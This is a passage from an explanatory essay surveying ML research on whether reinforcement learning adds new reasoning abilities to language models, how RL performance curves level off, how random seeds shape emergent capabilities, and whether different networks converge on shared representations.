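*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results, in per cent, on the mathematics problems it was trained on and on similar new ones.

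| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The same pattern appeared in several other models, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained model was better with one attempt, but the base model caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook it. On AIME 2024, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

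Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it had one for five of six, which is thinner evidence. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

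Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. The answers resembled those the base model was already most likely to give, though this test covered only two problems. The researchers conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered less. Yue and colleagues compared six, and all of them raised pass@1 on new problems, from 10.2 per cent to between 23.8 and 28.1 per cent. Pass@256 ended between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent, with three of the six slightly above the base model's 69.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always reduce coverage, at least in short runs.

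In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A Qwen model trained this way on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its own base model however many attempts each was given. Distillation can thus give a small model abilities that reinforcement learning did not, but only if a stronger model already exists.

### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning could eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities. ProRL, another 2025 project, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, this prolonged training uncovered solution strategies that were beyond the base model. But the variety of tasks and the special measures used to keep training stable may also have contributed to the result.

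Cheng and colleagues found that coverage can grow even in a run of 200 steps. In most of their comparisons, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training Qwen on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. The training data also mattered, as adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics problems reversed the direction of change in its coverage of a programming test.

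Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, for example, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

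A strategy that is missing from 16 answers may still be within the base model's reach. If the model uses it 2 per cent of the time, there is a 72 per cent chance that it won't appear in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues argue that training can produce all these results by changing how often a model chooses each strategy. In their simplified mathematical model, if training covers only one problem, the probability of a strategy on a new problem is proportional to

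*p* × *g*^*c*,

where *p* is the strategy's old probability on the new problem, *g* is the factor by which its probability has grown on the training problem, and *c* measures how similar the two problems are. With more training problems, each adds a factor of the same kind.

Suppose the model uses strategy A 90 per cent of the time and strategy B 10 per cent of the time on both problems. Only B works on the training problem, and training reverses the percentages there, so *g* is 1/9 for A and 9 for B. If *c* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 for A and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for B, so the model will now use each strategy half the time on the new problem. This raises the model's chance of choosing the right strategy from 10 to 50 per cent if the new problem requires B, but lowers it from 90 to 50 per cent if the problem requires A.

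The same mechanism can make an ability look new. If a valid strategy has a probability of 0.01 per cent, a model has about a 10 per cent chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the probability to 1 per cent, the model is almost certain to use it in the same number of attempts. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so the dispute is partly about how improbable an ability must be before it counts as absent.

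*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by combining simpler skills that a model can already practise. For example, if a task has five steps and the model gets each right 10 per cent of the time, it will complete the task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training at first rewards only the separate steps and raises the success rate on each to 90 per cent, the model will complete the whole task 59 per cent of the time.

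*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that a suitable curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can make some unsolvable problems solvable for a model. It points out that the problems which most require new ways of reasoning give no training signal, because the model never solves them. If this approach works widely, a base model's initial failures would not limit what it can eventually learn.

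### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows with the amount of reinforcement learning. They fitted the share of new problems that a model solves per attempt with the formula

*R(C)* = *R₀* + (*A* − *R₀*)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and *R₀* is the share solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

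A training recipe with a low ceiling can look better at first. Suppose two recipes both start at 20 per cent and have a *B* of 2. The slower one has a ceiling of 60 per cent and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor). The faster one has a ceiling of 50 per cent and makes half its gain in 1,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the faster recipe is at 35 per cent and the slower one is at 28. After 4,000, the faster recipe is at 48 per cent and the slower one is at 52, which is above the faster recipe's ceiling, so more compute will not let the faster one catch up.

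The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. When Khatri and colleagues changed choices in their starting recipe, several of them moved the ceiling:

- Two newer loss functions, GSPO and CISPO, reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, an older one.
- Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. It reduced small mismatches between the program that writes the answers and the program that updates the weights.
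- Using more questions per update slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling.
- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 had the same effect.

Other choices mainly changed the speed. Updating the weights while the model continued to write answers reduced idle time and made training much more efficient, but performance reached a similar ceiling. Different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference to speed or the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues say the choice of training problems also mainly affects speed, although in one of their tests, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised the ceiling.

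Whether a training choice affects the ceiling or only the speed depends on the rest of the recipe. After combining the best choices, Khatri and colleagues undid them one at a time, training each version for up to 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the loss function and the numerical precision now made little difference to the smaller model's ceiling, though the extra precision still helped a larger model. Some poor choices therefore do less harm in a good recipe than in a weaker one.

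Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and accurately predicted performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues tested performance across several subjects and found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training data and the subject.

Each curve also applies to only one base model and one set of training data. When Khatri and colleagues switched to a much larger mixture-of-experts model, the larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. They leave to future work a scaling law that covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Without one, these curves cannot predict how much reinforcement learning would improve a base model that nobody has yet trained this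 way.

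## Repeating a training run with another random seed

The random seed of a training run determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Engineers choose the architecture, data and objective, but they usually leave the seed to chance. If a capability appears with only some seeds, a setup that produced it once may not produce it again with a different seed.

Loss hardly depends on the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-weight model, which differed only in their starting weights and data order. The standard deviation of their losses was 0.008, and it was almost as large when only the starting weights or only the data order varied. Individual capabilities can vary much more between seeds, which bears on a dispute about why some capabilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

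### The dispute over emergent capabilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argue that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, because those models lack them. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, while those with at least 13 billion did much better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion.

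Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected its architecture or its objective. But Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, beat chance once it had 540 billion weights, so the problem was a lack of scale. The size required for a task also varies between models. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion weights did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and changes to the architecture may explain this.

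Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and a test counts the answer only if all *L* tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, which is only an approximation, the model's score is

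*p*^*L*.

The table shows the score, in per cent, for answers of ten tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 0.6 |
| 70 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 10.7 |
| 90 | 34.9 |
| 99 | 90.4 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent barely changes the score, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent adds 24 points. On a test of 100 questions, each of the two weakest models would most likely score zero, so it would appear to lack the ability.

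Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. If a model raises its probability for the right one of two options from 45 to 55 per cent, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1, but the squared error of its probability falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 per cent of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple-choice grading. That figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tests used those rules, but the jumps in LaMDA's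 results also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same tasks by squared error.

Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation because it does not explain why accuracy rises when it does. The two groups agree on much of the evidence but disagree about which measure matters. A smooth measure is better for forecasting, but it can improve long before a model is useful. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting and multiplication. Accuracy took 3 to 15 times as long to reach 50 per cent as the log-probability of the right answer took to get halfway through its rise. At that halfway point, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent.

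### Hundreds of seeds

Both sides of this dispute relied on curves that usually had one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the seed.

The researchers trained models on two tasks, counting and addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write all the numbers from one to the other. It trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and was tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and was tested on numbers of 40. To make addition feasible, the researchers marked the positions of the digits and let the model write its answer backwards. For each model size, they used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

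At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that handled the longer problems and one of models that mostly failed. Scaling curves drawn in the usual way, with one run per size, rose steadily in some cases and jumped in others, although the architecture and data were the same.

For addition, the most common accuracy also rose suddenly at a certain size. But the share of runs that got more than 20 per cent of the problems right grew gradually around that size, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The change was mostly in the chance of success, which is the quantity *R* from the first section, for a distribution *D* of setups that differ only in their seed.

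A smooth change in this chance can produce a jump in scores. Suppose a successful run scores 95 per cent and a failed run scores 5, and the chance of success at six increasing model sizes is 10, 25, 40, 60, 75 and 90 per cent. The average score over many seeds rises smoothly from 14 to 86 per cent, but a laboratory that trains only one model per size does not see this average. Its most likely results are 5, 5, 5, 95, 95 and 95, which look like a threshold between the third size and the fourth. In 46 per cent of such experiments, the scores make a single jump from 5 to 95, but the size at which it happens varies. In nearly all the others, the scores go up and down as the models grow.

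A 25 per cent chance of success need not stop anyone who can afford to repeat the run, because ten attempts will include at least one success 94 per cent of the time. Repetition is useless if the model is too small to represent the solution, and Zhao and colleagues found such limits too. Single-layer models trained to count never coped with the longer sequences, however wide they were, even though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads (units that each carry out attention separately) per layer. Most runs at these minimum sizes still failed, so the size at which a typical run succeeds can be much larger than the size a capability needs.

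When the researchers made the counting models wider, the chance of success first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the average over all runs hid two opposite trends.

### Whether the clusters come from the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applied to Zhao and colleagues, who had scored answers by exact matching. Zhao's group therefore scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. They didn't use the average loss because a single wrong digit in a long answer barely affects it. The addition models still formed two clusters. The failed counting runs were more spread out, but they still formed a separate group at the sizes where the split in accuracy was clearest.

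Larger models would have been too expensive to train from scratch many times, so the researchers started from existing Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They repeated this with 80 sets of random weights for each mixture.

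When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the training data, most of the models with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero. At 10 per cent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around 25 per cent or better. The models with 1.5 billion weights all reached that level when only 10 per cent of the data were questions. Raising the share of questions and using a larger model therefore had much the same effect on a model's chance of reaching that level.

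Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so "success" in this experiment mostly meant learning to reply with one of the option letters. The original Qwen models already had this modest skill. The experiment is more informative about scoring. In the 0.5-billion-weight models whose training data was 10 per cent questions, the loss on MMLU also formed more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected a single peak, but the loss on ordinary text had one smooth peak.

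In a third experiment, a model succeeds or fails depending on which rule of grammar it learns. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front and say "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule, moving whichever auxiliary comes first, gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on questions that fitted both rules and on statements whose structure favoured one rule or the other. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions.

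When 90 per cent of the statements favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, but which rule they learned depended on the seed. Most scored 100 per cent, and some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule. Even when all the statements favoured the correct rule, a few seeds produced models that learned the wrong one.

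### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

These experiments don't show what a lucky run learns that an unlucky one does not. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates this question in the Pythia language models. It uses five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from throughout training.

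In the repetition task, the model reads a string of tokens followed by the same string without its last token, and must supply that token. All ten models with 160 million weights succeeded, as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never learned the task. Ten successes out of ten are good evidence of reliability but not proof, since a setup that works three times in four would succeed in all ten runs about 6 per cent of the time.

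The seed also affected when a model learned the task, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token typically stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints. Probability is continuous, so exact-match scoring cannot have created these jumps.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. Each attention head produces a map that sets how much each token draws on every earlier token. The researchers copied these maps between checkpoints in four steps:

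- They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded the attention map of every head.
- They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's map with the later version and leaving all the weights unchanged.
- They repeated this for each head and selected the 16 heads whose replacement most increased the probability of the right token.
- They replaced the maps of all 16 heads at once.

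The earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one could. It already had the weights needed to use the information but had not learned which tokens to attend to. In the repetition task, the model needed both a selected head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token it had to copy.

The same method worked for three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list. However, some improvement was likely because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the improvement. For the 410-million-weight models, they compared the heads selected for different prompts in the repetition task. The sets overlapped nearly five times as much as random choices would, which suggests that most of these heads serve the task in general. Prompts within one task became solvable at different times, so a test that averages over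 many prompts would show a smoother rise than a test on any one of them.

Attention patterns may be hard to learn because a nearly correct one can be useless. Baherwani and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task in which a transformer reads 16 random binary digits and must predict 16 more. Each new digit is 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that attends to only two of the right three predicts no better than chance, since the third can always reverse the answer. The gradient is therefore little help in training until the model is close to the whole pattern. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly as pairs of heads learned which digits determined one of the outputs.

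The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the earlier digits. There are 560 ways to choose three digits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. With eight digits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right digits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

Adding attention heads consistently helped. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head has a separate chance of learning the pattern. If that chance were 10 per cent, at least one head would learn it in 57 per cent of runs with eight heads and 97 per cent of runs with 32. This could explain why larger models succeed with more seeds.

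The difficulty also depends on the architecture, so a skill that only some seeds learn in one architecture may be easy to learn in another. MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed rule for combining positions instead of using attention, learned the task with binary digits about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse than the transformer on a task with cellular automata, and Mamba and xLSTM did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

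### Variation in ordinary language models

The seed matters less for a language model's overall test scores. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) trained extra Pythia models so that each size had ten seeds. Across all 50 runs, they found that training was largely consistent, with similar phases at similar times. Only two runs had unusual final scores, both from models with 410 million weights whose loss had spiked during training.

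Models with similar scores still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and most pairs of runs ended at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a pair at 0.5 would give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. The seed can therefore affect which questions a model gets right without much effect on its score.

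Even a temporary failure can recur across seeds. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that nine Pythia runs with 160 million weights all did worse than chance on a task with a repeated name for part of their training. Their lowest accuracy varied with the seed, and was 14.7 per cent in one run and 36.3 per cent in another.

In larger models, scores on single tests can vary a lot between seeds. Allen-Zhu found that in models with 1.3 billion weights, the seed could change scores by up to 9 percentage points on FDA, a test that relies heavily on retrieving information from documents, and by up to 8 on SWDE, a similar test. Similar differences remained when he kept the data order fixed and varied only the starting weights.

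This variation can mislead researchers who compare setups with one run each. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) examines models with 154 million weights that trained on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. Some setups learned more efficiently than a model without this preparation in one run and less efficiently in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports steadier results across three seeds. The average score over many tests improved by 1.7 to 1.9 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

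### Whether scale removes the randomness

Larger models become more reliable at a given skill, but chance may still decide whether they learn harder ones. Baherwani and colleagues found that most seeds of models with about 124 million weights often lacked a skill called indirect object identification. For example, a model with this skill can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Every seed could repeat a string at roughly this size, but this slightly harder skill still depended on luck.

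A simple model shows how this could continue. Suppose a skill has the same small chance of appearing at every training step, as in Carter's model of hard steps in evolution. If it takes 50,000 steps on average, it will appear within the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run 94 per cent of the time. A harder skill that takes 500,000 steps on average will appear only 25 per cent of the time. If a larger model learns both ten times faster, the easier skill is almost certain to appear and the harder one has a 94 per cent chance. An even harder skill, which almost never appeared in the smaller model, then has a 25 per cent chance.

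*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports a related pattern in next-token predictions. Early in training, models with different seeds became more alike, and then they diverged. Only the larger models later became more alike again. Predictions of common words converged faster and more reliably than predictions of rare ones. This fits the idea that scale removes the randomness from easy material first. However, rare words are not the same as difficult skills, and none of these experiments tested skills like planning a long project.

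Researchers cannot settle the matter using the largest AI systems, because a training run at that scale costs too much to repeat dozens of times. Allen-Zhu makes the same point about comparing architectures at industrial scale. The largest set of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, each run took about 9 × 10^21 operations, roughly a thousandth of a run of 10^25 operations.

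When each model size is trained only once, a failure could be due to the model being too small or to an unlucky seed. GPT-3's failure on Word in Context is consistent with either. Successive models from a developer also differ in their data, architecture and later training, so a capability that appears in the newest one could result from any of these changes or from chance.

When a model lacks a skill, developers can also add relevant data or continue training from an earlier checkpoint. Adding data was enough to make all 80 of the smaller Qwen models answer in the right format. Released models are therefore a filtered sample, so abilities may seem to arise more reliably than they do across all training runs.

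## Whether different networks learn the same representations

Networks trained from different seeds can get similar scores and still answer many questions differently. Researchers have looked inside networks to see whether they process their inputs in the same way. If networks with different architectures, data and objectives did process inputs in the same way, this would suggest that what they learn depends mostly on the world and less on the training setup.

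Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation. Two networks can store the same information in different units, so researchers compare the relations between inputs within each network, rather than comparing the lists number by number. For example, they check whether each network represents a dog and a wolf similarly.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

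*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like these shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either will learn the same representation of the world that produced them.

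The researchers give three reasons to expect more convergence as models and their training data grow:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so a model that trains on more tasks has fewer options.
- If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to come close to it, whatever its architecture.
- Networks have a simplicity bias, which Huh and colleagues think is stronger in larger models, so large models should avoid needlessly complicated representations.

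They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one picture and one word. These learners compare how often two observations, *a* and *b*, occur close together with how often they would do so by chance. The result is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log(*P*(*a*, *b*)/(*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))).

Suppose thunder and lightning each occur in 1 per cent of moments, and both occur in 0.5 per cent. If they were independent, they would coincide in only 0.01 per cent. They coincide 50 times as often as that, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 50, or about 3.9. After enough training, the similarity between two representations equals the PMI of the two observations, apart from a constant. In the idealised world, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching words do, so a model trained only on pictures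 and one trained only on words learn the same similarities.

Colours give some support for this outside the idealised world. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and compared these similarities with those in language models trained only on text. Both roughly matched how similar the colours look to people.

The proof doesn't apply when pictures and sentences carry different information. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that missing information limits how similar two models can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made language models' representations more similar to those of vision models.

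### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Huh and colleagues mainly measure how much nearest neighbours overlap. Suppose a vision model sees pictures of five things, a language model reads their captions, and each model represents each thing by a single number. The table shows these numbers and each thing's nearest neighbour.

| Thing | Vision model | Nearest neighbour | Language model | Nearest neighbour |
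|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | Wolf | 1 | Cat |
| Wolf | 1 | Dog | 3 | Dog |
| Cat | 3 | Wolf | 0 | Dog |
| Car | 8 | Bus | 8 | Bus |
| Bus | 10 | Car | 10 | Car |

The models give the same nearest neighbour for the wolf, the car and the bus, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. If we count each thing's two nearest neighbours instead of one, eight of the ten match and the overlap is 0.8. The overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* things, which is 0.25 for one neighbour and 0.5 for two.

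This measure ignores most information about distance. If the language model placed the car and the bus at 108 and 110, every neighbour would stay the same.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes distances into account. For each of two models, researchers make a table showing how similar the model's representations of each pair of inputs are. They shift the values so that each row and column averages zero, then measure how closely the two tables match, using a calculation much like a correlation. CKA is 1 if one table is a constant multiple of the other. Rotating all of a model's representations together, or enlarging them all by the same factor, does not change CKA.

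Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. For each image, they found its neighbours, the other images that a model represented most similarly. The models that did well on many visual tasks had similar neighbours, while the weaker models differed more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

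However, the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, so on average they shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects major differences or strong similarity obscured by noise.

### The dispute over chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can seem more alike by chance, partly because they are wider. In a very wide network with random representations, each input is almost unrelated to every other input. The similarity tables of two such networks therefore look much the same, and their CKA is high even though they have nothing in common. CKA's chance level grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs, while the chance level of neighbour overlap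 doesn't depend on width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took as their threshold, τ, a score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. They then replaced the original score, *s*, with

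(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ),

or with 0 if *s* was below τ. Suppose a small model has a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, while a larger model has a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the larger model now looks less similar.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another, but found little evidence of convergence on the distances themselves. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours.

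In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that this pattern arises because models represent each object as a combination of a few attributes. Two models might both represent a zebra as a striped animal with four legs but give the stripes different weights. Both would then place each object near the things that share many of its attributes, but the exact distances would differ because they depend on the weights.

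*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers all the inputs at once and depends on distances. To separate these differences, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. In the example with five things, the vision model's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car and car to bus. The language model's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to bus. The trees share two of their four links.

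In a study by You and colleagues, more capable models shared more of these links, even after the correction for chance. This trend weakened when the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths. They conclude that models converge on some global structure, though much less on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both this result and the correction. In the vision and language models they examined, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined nearest neighbours, as both shared links do in the example. The tree therefore adds little to what neighbour overlap already measures.

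Their objection to the correction concerns the search for the best layers. If the pairs are random, the expected CKA of two layers is

√(*d*₁*d*₂)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of inputs, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of independent directions in which their representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, it is 0.10 if both dimensions are 100 and 0.39 if both are 400. The threshold for the best match follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that matches best. If that level rises faster with model size than the best match does, the correction can remove or reverse a real trend.

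Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the trend kept its direction after the correction in all four families. The trend could therefore have disappeared because the correction was applied to a maximum over layers.

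This reply weakens the case against global convergence but does not establish that it happens. Shi and colleagues tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three scores in random order rise steadily one time in six. In LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when they corrected the score for each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, which they had not expected. Even neighbour overlap fell with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ when the representations were scaled differently. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

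The number of inputs also affects the scores. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, each one has closer neighbours, so the models must match on finer distinctions. But the chance level fell even faster, so the overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times. A low score can therefore be evidence of a real relationship.

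### Similarity before training

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that language models' representations were more alike before training than after it. The study gave 800 questions to 14 models from eight families and to untrained versions with random weights. Average CKA between models was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones, and neighbour overlap was 0.592 and 0.435 respectively. This is the opposite of what we would expect if networks become alike because they learn about the same world.

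Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity between language models to their shared architecture. Even with random weights, a transformer combines the tokens of its input, so two questions with many words in common probably get similar representations in any transformer. On this account, training makes models less alike as each develops its own way of processing text. Convergent intelligence in animals raises a similar problem, since it may be partly due to the neurons they all inherited.

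The size of the gap between trained and untrained models is uncertain. When Usama and Chang sorted the questions by difficulty, average CKA for the trained models was between 0.83 and 0.90, close to the figure for the untrained ones. The result may therefore depend on which layers and questions are averaged. The CKA scores are also not corrected for chance. Chance cannot explain the difference in neighbour overlap, however, because the chance level for that measure is below 0.01.

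Shared architecture is also a poor explanation for the similarity between vision and language models. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model have no input in common, so there is no obvious reason why they would give matching neighbours to pictures and their captions. Usama and Chang's result therefore counts more against claims that language models converge with each other than against Huh and colleagues' comparison of pictures with text.

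Differences in architecture can also prevent networks from learning the same representations. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how simulated scenes change after an action. Each network received its images through a different pretrained vision model. The predictors whose vision models were transformers mostly became more similar during training. The predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional network, remained different from the rest, although all the predictors had the same design and objective.

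### The same picture from different networks

Neural networks can produce the same output with very different internal structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) demonstrated this with small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. The researchers could also draw each internal unit's output as a picture, which showed how the network built up its image.

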